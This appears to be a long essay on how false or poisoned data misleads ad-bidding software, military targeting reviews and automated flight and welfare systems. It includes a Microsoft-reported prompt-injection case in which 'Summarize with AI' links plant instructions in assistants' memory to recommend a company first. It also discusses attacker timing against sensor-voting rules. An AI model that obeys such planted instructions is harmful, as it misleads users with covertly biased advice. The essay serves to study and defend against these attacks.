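By the fifth week, the advertiser's recorded results have nearly doubled, while real sign-ups have fallen by 79%. A test of the software's predictions would find nothing wrong, because the software predicts five sign-ups per hundred clicks on the fraudster's site, and five are recorded. The fraud would show up only if someone compared the recorded sign-ups with a separate source, such as a list of paying customers.

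Many advertisers apparently do not make that comparison while a campaign is running. Advanced Television's *Study* (2026) reports a survey in which four in five marketers said they adjusted campaigns mainly on signals other than verified purchases. When they later checked those adjustments against sales, roughly 35% found that the adjustments did not hold up. Some caution about these figures is warranted because the survey came from a council run by Affinity Solutions, which has a commercial interest in how advertisers measure results.

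Accidental errors can mislead bidding software in the same way. In *Saving ROAS with Data Exclusions*, the advertising consultant Nils Rooijmans describes a client whose tracking went wrong for three days and recorded roughly 40% of sales at about 135% of their real value. If those sales were otherwise typical, the average sale looked 14% more valuable than it was, and software that aimed for a fixed return on each dollar would have bid too much. An equal exaggeration on every website would leave their ranking unchanged, as the shared bias did in the health agency's choice between two programmes, but the advertiser would still overpay on all of them.

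Google lets advertisers tell the software to ignore data from the dates when tracking failed. Google's *Use data exclusions for conversion data outages* advises them to act quickly and warns that performance may still fluctuate. The tool works for faults with known dates but is of little use against a fraudster who mixes fake sales with real ones every day.

The best-known prosecution for advertising fraud involved fake audiences rather than fake sales. Aleksandr Zhukov, a Russian national, and several others ran a scheme called Methbot. They loaded advertisements onto counterfeit web pages and programmed bots "to appear and behave like human internet users", according to prosecutors quoted in Vumetric's *Russian 'King of Fraud' sentenced to 10 years for Methbot scheme* (2021). A jury in New York convicted Zhukov of wire fraud and money laundering in 2021. The U.S. Department of Justice said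 more than $7 million was stolen from advertisers, publishers, platforms and others. The court sentenced Zhukov to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3,827,493. The Department's *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts* reports the recovery of another $15.1 million in a related case against Sergey Ovsyannikov and others.

Targeted banners cost $4.20 per thousand in Neumann and colleagues' study, and at that price $7 million would buy about 1.7 billion of them. Each fake view involved too little money to matter to anyone, but all of them moved money in the same direction. Methbot counts as data poisoning in the broad sense because the false records were deliberate. The government's figures measure what victims paid, but they do not establish that bidding software learned from the fake views and raised its bids, so the size of any additional loss from higher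 bids is unknown.

### Missing records and mismatched people

Ordinary tracking faults can also make an advertiser abandon something that works. In July 2026 the Marketing + Media Alliance, an association of marketing executives, and the data company LiveRamp published *The Missing Piece*, a report on simulations of such faults. LiveRamp sells software for matching records to people and recommends such software as the remedy in its announcement (LiveRamp, 2026). The announcement describes the data as synthetic, but PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, says the simulations of missing data used real logs of 1.9 million ad views on four publishers' sites.

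The researchers used a model to rank the four publishers by how much they contributed to sales. The ranking stayed the same when they deleted 20% of the advertisement views at random, and when they deleted 26.9%, mainly from people who saw many advertisements. But deleting about 1% of all views, mostly from people who went on to buy, reversed the ranking.

Such a small loss can do this because buyers are rare. PPC Land gives a conversion rate of 1.82%. If buyers see as many advertisements as other people, they account for about 1.82% of the views, and a loss of 1% of all views could remove more than half of the buyers' records, from which the model learns what leads to a sale. The model's score on a standard measure of how well it separated buyers from non-buyers improved after the loss, so an analyst watching that score would have been reassured.

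Another simulation linked views to the wrong people, so half of the people matched to a view had not seen the advertisement. The campaign actually reached 30% of the population, increased sales by 25% and earned $1.50 for every dollar spent. The study reports a measured increase of 6.8% and a measured return of $0.43, both of which can be reproduced with simple arithmetic.

Suppose that 100 in every 10,000 people buy without the advertisement and 125 buy after seeing it. The group recorded as having seen it is half right and half wrong, so its rate is:

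½ × 125 + ½ × 100 = 112.5

The other 70% of the population includes the people who saw the advertisement without a correct record of it. They make up 15 of those 70 percentage points, which gives:

(15 × 125 + 55 × 100) ÷ 70 = 105.36

The measured increase is 112.5 ÷ 105.36 − 1, or 6.8%. The campaign appears to have produced only 7.14 extra sales instead of 25, which cuts the measured return from $1.50 to $0.43. A company that cancels any campaign with a return below $1 would cancel this one and lose 50 cents of profit for every dollar it stopped spending.

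By the same arithmetic, the campaign would still look profitable if at least 77% of the matches were correct. If half were wrong, a campaign would need a true return above $3.50 to look profitable.

According to PPC Land, the report describes the 50% figure as an illustrative lower bound, not a typical condition. Some actual matching may be nearly that inaccurate. Truthset, which sells tools for checking data, reported 51% accuracy for matching email addresses to postal addresses, according to a separate PPC Land article. That figure covers only one type of link, and a campaign that identifies people by account logins might do much better.

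Randomised trials were least distorted by missing records in the simulations, provided the analyst counted everyone assigned to each group. Such a trial still measured a return of $1.50 when the missing views belonged mostly to buyers. A trial that counted only people with a recorded view measured $0.91, and a non-randomised comparison showed an apparent loss of $2.65 instead of a profit. Mismatched identities could still undermine a trial if they put people in the wrong group at the start. The report describes the results as directional and says their size needs real-world testing.

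Mismatched people make advertising look less effective, while Gordon and colleagues found that comparisons without a trial make it look more effective. An advertiser's data could have both errors at once. They might partly offset each other, but they have different causes, so there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

### Product recommendations planted in AI assistants

Some companies now try to influence the advice that AI assistants give to individual customers. Microsoft (2026) found instructions hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Many assistants store a user's preferences between conversations. If the assistant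 saves the instruction with them, it may treat it as the user's own wish weeks later.

The stored preferences are collected data, so the model's training does not change, and each successful attempt affects only one user. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in links sent by email. The companies were ordinary businesses in fields such as finance, health and legal services, and one was a security vendor. Free software makes the buttons easy to add to a website, and its promoters describe it as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

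One of these prompts costs a customer money only if the assistant stores it, changes its advice because of it, and persuades the customer to buy something worse than they would have chosen otherwise. Microsoft documents the attempts and demonstrates the storage step with a fictional website, which an assistant saved as a trusted source. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and some of the reported behaviour no longer worked in its own Copilot. It gives no figures for how often advice or purchases changed. Its account of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider after a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical, as are its examples about cryptocurrency and children's games. Microsoft also sells security software that can search for these links.

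The test of the invented hot-dog page showed that planted text can change a chatbot's answer, but it did not involve a purchase either. A convincing experiment would randomly give half of a group of shoppers an assistant with a planted preference and compare what the two halves bought and paid. The average loss might be very small. Suppose 10,000 people click a button, the assistant stores the instruction for 30% of them, 10% of those later ask a relevant question, and 20% of those follow the advice. That makes 60 purchases, and if each costs the buyer $20 more than the best alternative, the total loss is $1,200. A single company that chose a cloud provider this way could lose far more than all 60 buyers combined.

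### When small errors become large losses

Large advertisers can create a similar concentration of risk by relying on a single measure. Suppose 100 managers each choose where to spend $500,000, and each has a 20% chance of picking the wrong channel. If they use separate data and make independent mistakes, about 20 will choose wrongly, and together they will usually misdirect between $6 million and $14 million. If all 100 follow the same report, there is an 80% chance that they misdirect nothing and a 20% chance that they misdirect all $50 million. The expected misdirected amount is $10 million in both cases, but with a shared report, an attacker who wants to move the whole budget has to corrupt only one source.

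*State of Data 2026* (2026), a report from the advertising industry association IAB, found that only 39% of US ad buyers combine the three leading methods of measurement. These are trials that measure what advertising adds, attribution of individual sales, and marketing mix models, which companies use to divide budgets between channels. Even when buyers combine methods, two that depend on the same tracking code will both count the same fake sign-up.

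A small error can therefore become expensive if it favours a single channel, especially when software responds by buying more ads there or the advertiser sets the budget using only one report. The advertiser can still stop the campaign to limit the loss, whereas an army that used commercial location data to help choose a target could not undo the strike.

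## Whether human checks stop false records in military targeting

An air strike cannot be undone, so a false record has to be caught before the launch. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the US military usually checks targets chosen in advance. US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list that analysts have built over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers check each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. On 28 February 2026, the targets still included a building in the Iranian town of Minab that had been a primary school for years.

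The reported cause is an outdated record, and nobody has reported poisoning. But officials have described in unusual detail how the false record got past successive reviewers, and an attacker's false record would have to get past them too.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood within the same outer wall as a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Its building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence was built between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. The watchtowers near the building were removed, three public entrances were opened, and the walls were painted blue and pink. A Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and notes an outdoor play area on Google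 Earth from 2017. Anyone who compared old and new images could have seen that the building's use had changed.

The 28th was a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign. Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. According to AP (2026), which reconstructed the day from videos, satellite images and interviews, the school's staff phoned parents to ask them to fetch their children. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on the way. He heard the explosions ten minutes after driving off.

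The weapons hit at least five buildings in the compound. AP could not verify how many struck the school. Erfan (2026) summarizes a later Bloomberg investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* and puts the number at two Tomahawk cruise missiles.

Counts of the dead differ. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, identified 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) says a UN mission also reported 157 deaths. Iranian figures vary more. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) reports that Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva spoke of 150 dead students. Other Iranian officials said at least 175 people died, and state media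 counted 168 children and 14 adults. The Airwars figure has the firmest basis because it is matched to names. Iran published no list of the dead and kept most foreign journalists out of the country.

### Why nobody corrected the record

Officers at Central Command set the coordinates for the strike using data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets. People briefed on the military's preliminary findings told The New York Times that the agency's coding still labelled the school a military target. When such data is old, officers are supposed to check it against newer pictures from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. In March investigators did not yet know why nobody had checked. The DIA had long focused more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy.

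One analyst had noticed the change, according to later reporting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a June Los Angeles Times report, apparently Bloomberg's story, that the analyst recorded the changes at the site in 2019 in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Reviewers then examined the building several more times, but nobody updated the database. A US official similarly told AP that the people who develop targets did not know the building was a school.

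The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated successor is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Minab was not an isolated case, since target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, complained to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". A review that relies entirely on the database can only confirm what the database already contains, and adding more reviewers who use the same source helps little. Checking a recent satellite picture once would have been more useful than all the revalidations.

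The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises CNN's July reporting, in which three sources said that the software for developing targets repeatedly displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders ignored them for "expediency". Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* adds that the alerts were automatic and that commanders were under intense pressure to designate targets quickly. If this is right, the process detected the problem and the people in charge decided to go ahead anyway. Some caution is reasonable, because the sources are unnamed and their story moves the blame from the analysts who kept the records to the commanders who used them.

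American doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command did this vetting.

Other people who might have objected had lost their jobs. According to Erfan's summary, the Pentagon under Hegseth cut the staff who work on reducing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's own team shrank from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told AP that the cuts stopped its work on the no-strike lists, which name protected places such as schools and hospitals. The lists were already out of date. Such a team can check targets independently because it starts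 by asking who uses a building now, rather than relying on the label in the target database.

### How warnings save time

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time to check each one. Suppose 30 reviewers have 12 hours each to examine 1,000 targets. That gives them 360 hours in all, or about 22 minutes per target. If a proper comparison of old images, new images and public sources takes two hours, they can check only 180 targets this way.

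Now suppose ten of the 1,000 records are false. If the reviewers choose their 180 targets at random, they can expect to examine 1.8 of the false records. If automatic warnings mark 200 targets as out of date, including nine with false records, reviewers who check only marked targets can expect to examine 8.1. The same staff would examine more than four times as many false records, even though the warnings don't identify which records are false.

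An army in a hurry therefore has more reason to heed such warnings, provided it is willing to postpone strikes on targets it has no time to check. For example, it could delay a strike on a naval base by a week to check a school that has stood next to it for ten years, because both will still be there.

### Whether AI was to blame

The main American targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets, and lets staff plan strikes in one program. Anthropic's language model Claude was part of it. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times writes that it helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

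Early reports largely cleared the software. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the human analysts who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. The sources argued that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have found the school. Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings.

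In September Bloomberg published a longer investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review listed overreliance on AI as one cause, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Maven had helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some people at Central Command expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, however, it added functions to Maven for re-examining the intelligence behind a target. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI goes further than the findings in the article beneath it.

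These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because Albergotti's sources were mostly explaining how the false record came about, while the officials in September were explaining why nobody caught it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI sped up the use of the faulty intelligence and left fewer opportunities to verify it, but did not necessarily create it.

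Reports differ on how the school site became a target. EconoTimes cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended it, but Albergotti's sources thought the compound was probably on the older list that people had compiled. Both could be true if Maven drew its suggestion from that list. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. EconoTimes notes that, with the inquiry unpublished, AI's role remains unresolved.

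The mistaken expectation about Maven is probably the most useful detail, because it suggests how software can make a check worse without producing any error of its own. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 10% of false records. The same reviewer relaxes when software is supposed to be checking too, and then misses 50%. If the software catches a share *c* of the false records, and its misses are independent of the reviewer's, the share that gets past both is:

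0.5 × (1 − *c*)

The share of false records that gets through is below the original 10% only if the software catches more than 80% of them. Software that catches half would raise the share from 10% to 25%. If the software was not designed to check the underlying data, it catches none and the share rises to 50%.

### What is official

The Pentagon has not published its findings. For months it has said publicly that the strike is under investigation, and nearly everything known about the causes comes from anonymous sources.

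| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The military is investigating the strike | The Pentagon, on the record |
| An American missile hit the school | Unnamed officials, supported by video and satellite images |
| The target record was outdated | Unnamed people briefed on the inquiry |
| An analyst noted the change in 2019 | Unnamed officials, in reports by Bloomberg and AP |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Three unnamed sources who spoke to CNN |
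| Staff relied too much on AI | Unnamed officials involved in the internal review |

The claim about the outdated record is fairly well supported, since several news organisations obtained it from different people and the satellite images are consistent with it. The claims about ignored warnings and AI depend on fewer sources, and documents that nobody outside the government has seen could change these conclusions.

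President Trump at first blamed Iran, and in June he still said "I don't think it was us". In July he conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have been responsible. The head of Central Command said on 19 May that the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In a letter dated 13 July, 25 senators cited press reports that the investigator had submitted the findings in April, and demanded the full text (U.S. Senate, 2026). Senators also drafted a defence bill that would hold back much of Hegseth's travel money until the report arrives, according to an AP story on WOKV's website.

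According to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials intended to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. Five days later, Hegseth said that the investigation was continuing and the results would come out "when the time comes", according to *Хегсет* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency РИА Новости. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

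The delay affects targeting as well as accountability. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Central Command restricted access to interviews with those involved, although other commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could have learned from them. Sources also told CNN that nobody had ordered the usual final stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official disputed the implied criticism and said the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage.

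### The embassy in Belgrade

Something similar happened without AI targeting software in May 1999, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had selected the building, believing it was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency.

George Tenet, the CIA's director, explained the error to a congressional committee that July. An officer had estimated the arms agency's position from its street address, using a technique unsuited to the task, and had identified the wrong building. The embassy had moved to that site in 1996, but none of the databases that the military and intelligence agencies used to validate targets gave its correct location. Reviewers checked the coordinates against those databases and found nothing wrong. Tenet acknowledged that this check was circular and could not have exposed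 the original mistake.

One intelligence officer doubted the location and told colleagues, but the strike went ahead. At Minab, too, one person apparently had the right information but no effective way to get it to someone who could remove the target. According to The New York Times, the planners in 1999 assumed that the CIA had verified the site, much as some Central Command staff later assumed that Maven would catch old data.

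"Database maintenance is one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort," Tenet told the committee, adding that it had suffered because the workforce was stretched thin. China never accepted that the bombing was a mistake, but no public evidence suggests that anyone planted the wrong location.

The Belgrade case weakens the argument that speed or AI was the main cause at Minab. The CIA nominated a single building and several headquarters reviewed it, but the reviews failed because they all relied on the same faulty data. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to consult another source, such as a person who had recently been on the street.

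### The reports about Lavender

Minab and Belgrade both involved a wrong label on a building, whereas Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly labelled people. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender analysed surveillance data on the people of Gaza and rated how likely each was to belong to an armed group. They said that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the number depended on where commanders set the threshold.

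The officers said that the army approved the system for wide use after a check of a sample found it right about 90% of the time. One of them described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is a militant. It said the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers are the only source for the 10% error rate and the 20-second figure.

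If the officers' figures are right, an error rate of 10% among 37,000 people means 3,700 were wrongly marked. Checking all 37,000 for 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of work. But what the check covers may be a bigger problem than how long it takes. Suppose 95% of those wrongly marked are men. Confirming that each person is male would then remove 185 of the 3,700 and leave 3,515 on the list, even if the reviewer spent ten minutes on each person. To catch most of the errors, reviewers would need to check something that false records are likely to fail.

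Nobody has reported poisoning in Lavender's case either. But a system that learns from examples of known militants would give an attacker more openings than a list of buildings would. Someone who got false examples into its training data could shift the ratings of many people at once, and a reviewer with 20 seconds to check each one would be very unlikely to notice.

### Corrupting an enemy's data on purpose

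Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that the spread of AI analysis makes data corruption possible as a military strategy. They cite the American use of Maven, military decision systems in Russia, China and Israel, and reports that Iran used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. The more an army relies on such tools, the more an enemy can gain by feeding them false information. Conti argued in 2025 that the United States should itself use data poisoning as a covert weapon.

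An attacker could try to make the enemy overlook a real target or strike a false one. Human checks offer much less protection against the first. Suppose an intelligence database contains 50,000 sites, of which 1,000 are on today's target list. An infiltrator changes one entry so that a missile depot appears as an empty warehouse. Even if reviewers examine all 1,000 listed targets perfectly, they will miss the depot because it is not on the list. Checking the other 49,000 sites at 20 minutes each would take more than 16,000 hours. Review before a strike is meant to protect civilians from a mistaken attack, and it does little to protect soldiers from a weapon that is mislabeled in the database.

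Fewer attackers would benefit from causing a strike on a school or an embassy. A government would rarely want its own civilians bombed, even if it could use their deaths in propaganda. A third country that wanted to set two others against each other would have a clearer motive. The accidental bombing in Belgrade caused a serious crisis between the United States and China.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission went further and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. If an enemy had corrupted a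 commander's data, the commander would still have to show that the checks were reasonable. That would be difficult at Minab even if someone had planted the false label, because the school had its own website and satellite pictures showed its playground.

Whether a side may plant false data depends largely on what the deception does. The protocol permits ruses of war, including camouflage, decoys and misinformation. Making a depot look like a warehouse in the enemy's records resembles camouflage, though hiding military equipment behind the label of a real hospital would put the hospital in danger. A backdoor that made the enemy's software classify ambulances as troop carriers would be far harder to defend, because it would directly cause civilian deaths, and the protocol requires constant care to spare civilians.

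Poisoning that only makes an enemy's targeting less accurate falls between these cases. The attacker cannot predict where the errors will fall, and some of them may fall on schools. This is the strongest objection to using indiscriminate poisoning as a weapon, and secrecy strengthens it, because hardly anyone outside a covert programme could assess the risk to civilians before the operation begins. Targeted poisoning gives the attacker more control, but only while the model stays in the system the attacker planned for. If the enemy reuses the model to direct ambulances or civilian air traffic, it will still contain the fault.

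### What an accident can show about an attack

There is no publicly confirmed case of data poisoning causing a military strike. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because armies investigate their own mistakes in secret and a planted record could look very much like a clerk's error. Without confirmed cases, any estimate of how often such an attack would succeed has to come from indirect evidence.

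For poisoning to cause a wrongful strike, an attacker has to get the false record into the system, planners have to select the target, and the record has to survive the checks. The probability is therefore:

P(strike) = P(record enters) × P(planners select it) × P(it passes the checks)

The Minab and Belgrade cases show that a false label can pass many reviews when the reviewers share a source. They don't show how hard it would be to break into a classified database, because neither involved a break-in. If an attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of inserting a false record, the attack is very unlikely to succeed even if the checks miss everything. If an insider can change entries at will, the checks are almost the only protection.

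These cases also don't show how often the checks fail. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days, but nobody has published how many false records reviewers caught beforehand. Minab became known because it went wrong. The checks might have stopped 5 other false records or 500, and the failure rate would be much lower if they had stopped 500.

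An accident can, however, show an attacker which weakness to exploit. At Minab, the correct information reportedly existed but never reached the database. An attacker might be able to cause the same outcome elsewhere by deleting one analyst's correction, or delaying it until after the strike, rather than inventing a military base. The outdated record left behind would be unusually convincing because old photographs and reports would match it.

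An attacker can also avoid the signs that reveal accidental errors. Warnings about old data depend on a record's date, and a forged record can carry a recent one. In the example with 1,000 targets, reviewers who used all 180 checks on the 200 targets marked as out of date would examine most of the stale records but never the forged one. If they chose targets at random, they would have an 18% chance of examining it. If they kept 36 checks for random picks among the 800 unmarked targets, that chance would be 4.5%, and they could expect to examine about 6.5 of the nine stale records among the marked targets instead of 8.1.

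## What happens when automated systems act on bad data without review

Several people could have stopped the strike on Minab after the false record reached the target list, but many automated systems act before anyone can object. A flight computer would be useless if a pilot had to approve each movement of the tail, and a lender that promises instant loans cannot have a clerk read every application. In such systems, the harm from a false input depends largely on how many sources the system uses and whether anyone can stop or undo what it does.

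Accident investigators and public inquiries publish far more about automated systems that acted on bad data than armies publish about their strikes, so readers can often trace a loss to the false input. But the best-documented cases involve fixed rules written by programmers, so they are only partial evidence about systems that learn.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The angle of attack is the angle at which an aircraft's wings meet the oncoming air. If it becomes too high, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it handle differently near a stall, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. When the angle of attack appeared too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.

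Every MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. When Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, its left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than its right one. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation, lists second by second how MCAS forced the nose down and the captain brought it back up. According to SINTEF (2020), a Norwegian research institute, MCAS could push again by up to 2.5 degrees if the reading was still high five seconds after a pilot had countered it. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

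In March 2019 the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began to give false readings after a normal take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes. This crash and the Lion Air crash killed 346 people in total, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Neither sensor fault appears to have been deliberate. The Lion Air error was a systematic bias, so reading the same sensor more often would not have helped.

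The evening before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft flew to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor, and MCAS pushed its nose down on that flight too. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not know they had been used. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Since the sensor and software were the same on both flights, the difference probably came from what the people on board knew. That supports the view that the decision process determines the harm, although two flights with different crews cannot rule out luck.

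An engineer had fitted the faulty refurbished sensor the day before the crash. A test after installation should have revealed its 21-degree error. KNKT could not establish whether the test had succeeded, because the engineer did not record the values and the photographs supplied as evidence showed a different aircraft.

Boeing originally limited MCAS to high speeds and to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. In March 2016 it extended the software to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. KNKT found that Boeing rated an unwanted activation as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and therefore did not have to analyse in detail what could cause one. Boeing's simulator tests covered a movement of 0.6 degrees but not one of 2.5, and none of them included a false sensor reading.

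Some people at Boeing had seen signs of trouble. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a 2012 simulation and called the result "catastrophic". In 2015 an engineer asked whether the design was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures". Boeing later told the committee that its experts had considered repeated activations from a faulty sensor and concluded that pilots could manage them with familiar techniques. Boeing was therefore relying on pilots to correct a system it had not told them about. It had also built a safer version of the system for a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

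Suppose a sensor gives a false reading on one flight in 100,000, and a fleet makes 500,000 flights a year. Software that relies on one sensor will act on a false reading about five times a year. If it acts only when two sensors both show a dangerous angle, and they fail independently, that falls to about once in 20,000 years. Real sensors are less independent, because the same workshop might set up both wrongly. KSL's *US House report* says the US regulator required MCAS to use two sensors before the MAX could return to service. When two sensors disagree, comparing them doesn't show which is wrong, but that matters less for MCAS because the aircraft can fly with it switched off.

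### How three units let a false reading through

An Airbus A330 has three units that supply its flight computers with the angle of attack, which they need throughout a flight. On 7 October 2008, one unit on Qantas flight 72 from Singapore to Perth began sending brief false values, or spikes, marked as valid data. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the official Australian investigation report, concluded that the unit had probably labelled one measurement as another, for example an altitude as an angle.

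The computers compared the three angles 25 times a second and followed these rules:

1. If one unit differed from the middle value by more than a set amount for over a second, they ignored that unit for the rest of the flight.
2. In normal conditions, they used the average of units 1 and 2 and limited how quickly that average could change.
3. If unit 1 or 2 jumped away from the middle value, they kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
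4. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they took a new average of units 1 and 2, without comparing it with unit 3 and without limiting the change.

The last rule assumed that any problem would be over by then. A short spike would have ended, and a long one would have led the computers to reject the unit. Two short spikes could defeat both protections if the second was present exactly when the waiting period ended. Airbus reproduced the aircraft's movement in a simulation with these values:

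| Time after the first spike began | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | About 2.3° | About 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | False spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, held from before |
| Less than 1 second | Spike ends | 2.3° | 2.3°, still held |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26° |

The final value was the average of 50.6 and 2.3 degrees, or about 26 degrees. An angle that high would mean that the aircraft was about to stall, so two protective functions responded at once. One moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the tail, by 4 degrees, and the other moved them by 6. The nose dropped, and for about 1.8 seconds the pilots' controls had no effect on it. People not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously injured. Less than three minutes later, another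 set of data spikes caused a smaller drop. The crew landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

Using the middle value throughout would have kept the angle near 2.3 degrees. According to the ATSB, the designers avoided this because the sensors for units 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both could be wrong in the same direction, making the middle value wrong even if the left sensor was correct. The method they chose guarded against this shared error but was still vulnerable to badly timed errors from a single unit.

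Other safeguards limited the harm. Below 500 feet, one of the protective functions acted only after two seconds of high readings, longer than a spike could last before the computers rejected the unit. The other worked only at high speed with the landing gear and flaps retracted. The same fault was therefore very unlikely to cause an aircraft to fly into the ground. MCAS had no comparable protection against a false reading soon after take-off.

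This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. The investigators never established what had triggered the fault, but they considered several explanations unlikely, including interference from a nearby naval radio station. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the unit. An accidental repeat is unlikely because random spikes will almost never arrive 1.2 seconds apart, but an attacker who controlled one unit and knew the rules could time the second spike correctly on every attempt. Airbus later redesigned the rules to remove the gap.

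### How Robodebt created debts from correct records

The flight computers on both types of aircraft received a false reading, but in Australia's Robodebt scheme, a computer could produce a false record from an accurate one. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover welfare payments from people who had earned more than they reported. It had their annual incomes from the tax office, but benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight. The scheme divided the annual income evenly over the year and treated the result as evidence of fortnightly earnings.

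Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight to someone with no income. A recipient can earn $150 without losing anything, and each further dollar reduces the payment by 50 cents. A woman works for half the year, earns $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She is then unemployed for 13 fortnights and correctly receives $600 in each.

| | Each of 13 working fortnights | Each of 13 unemployed fortnights | Whole year |
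|---|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 | $26,000 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 | $26,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $600 | $7,800 |
| Benefit allowed at the averaged income | Not claimed | $175 | $2,275 |
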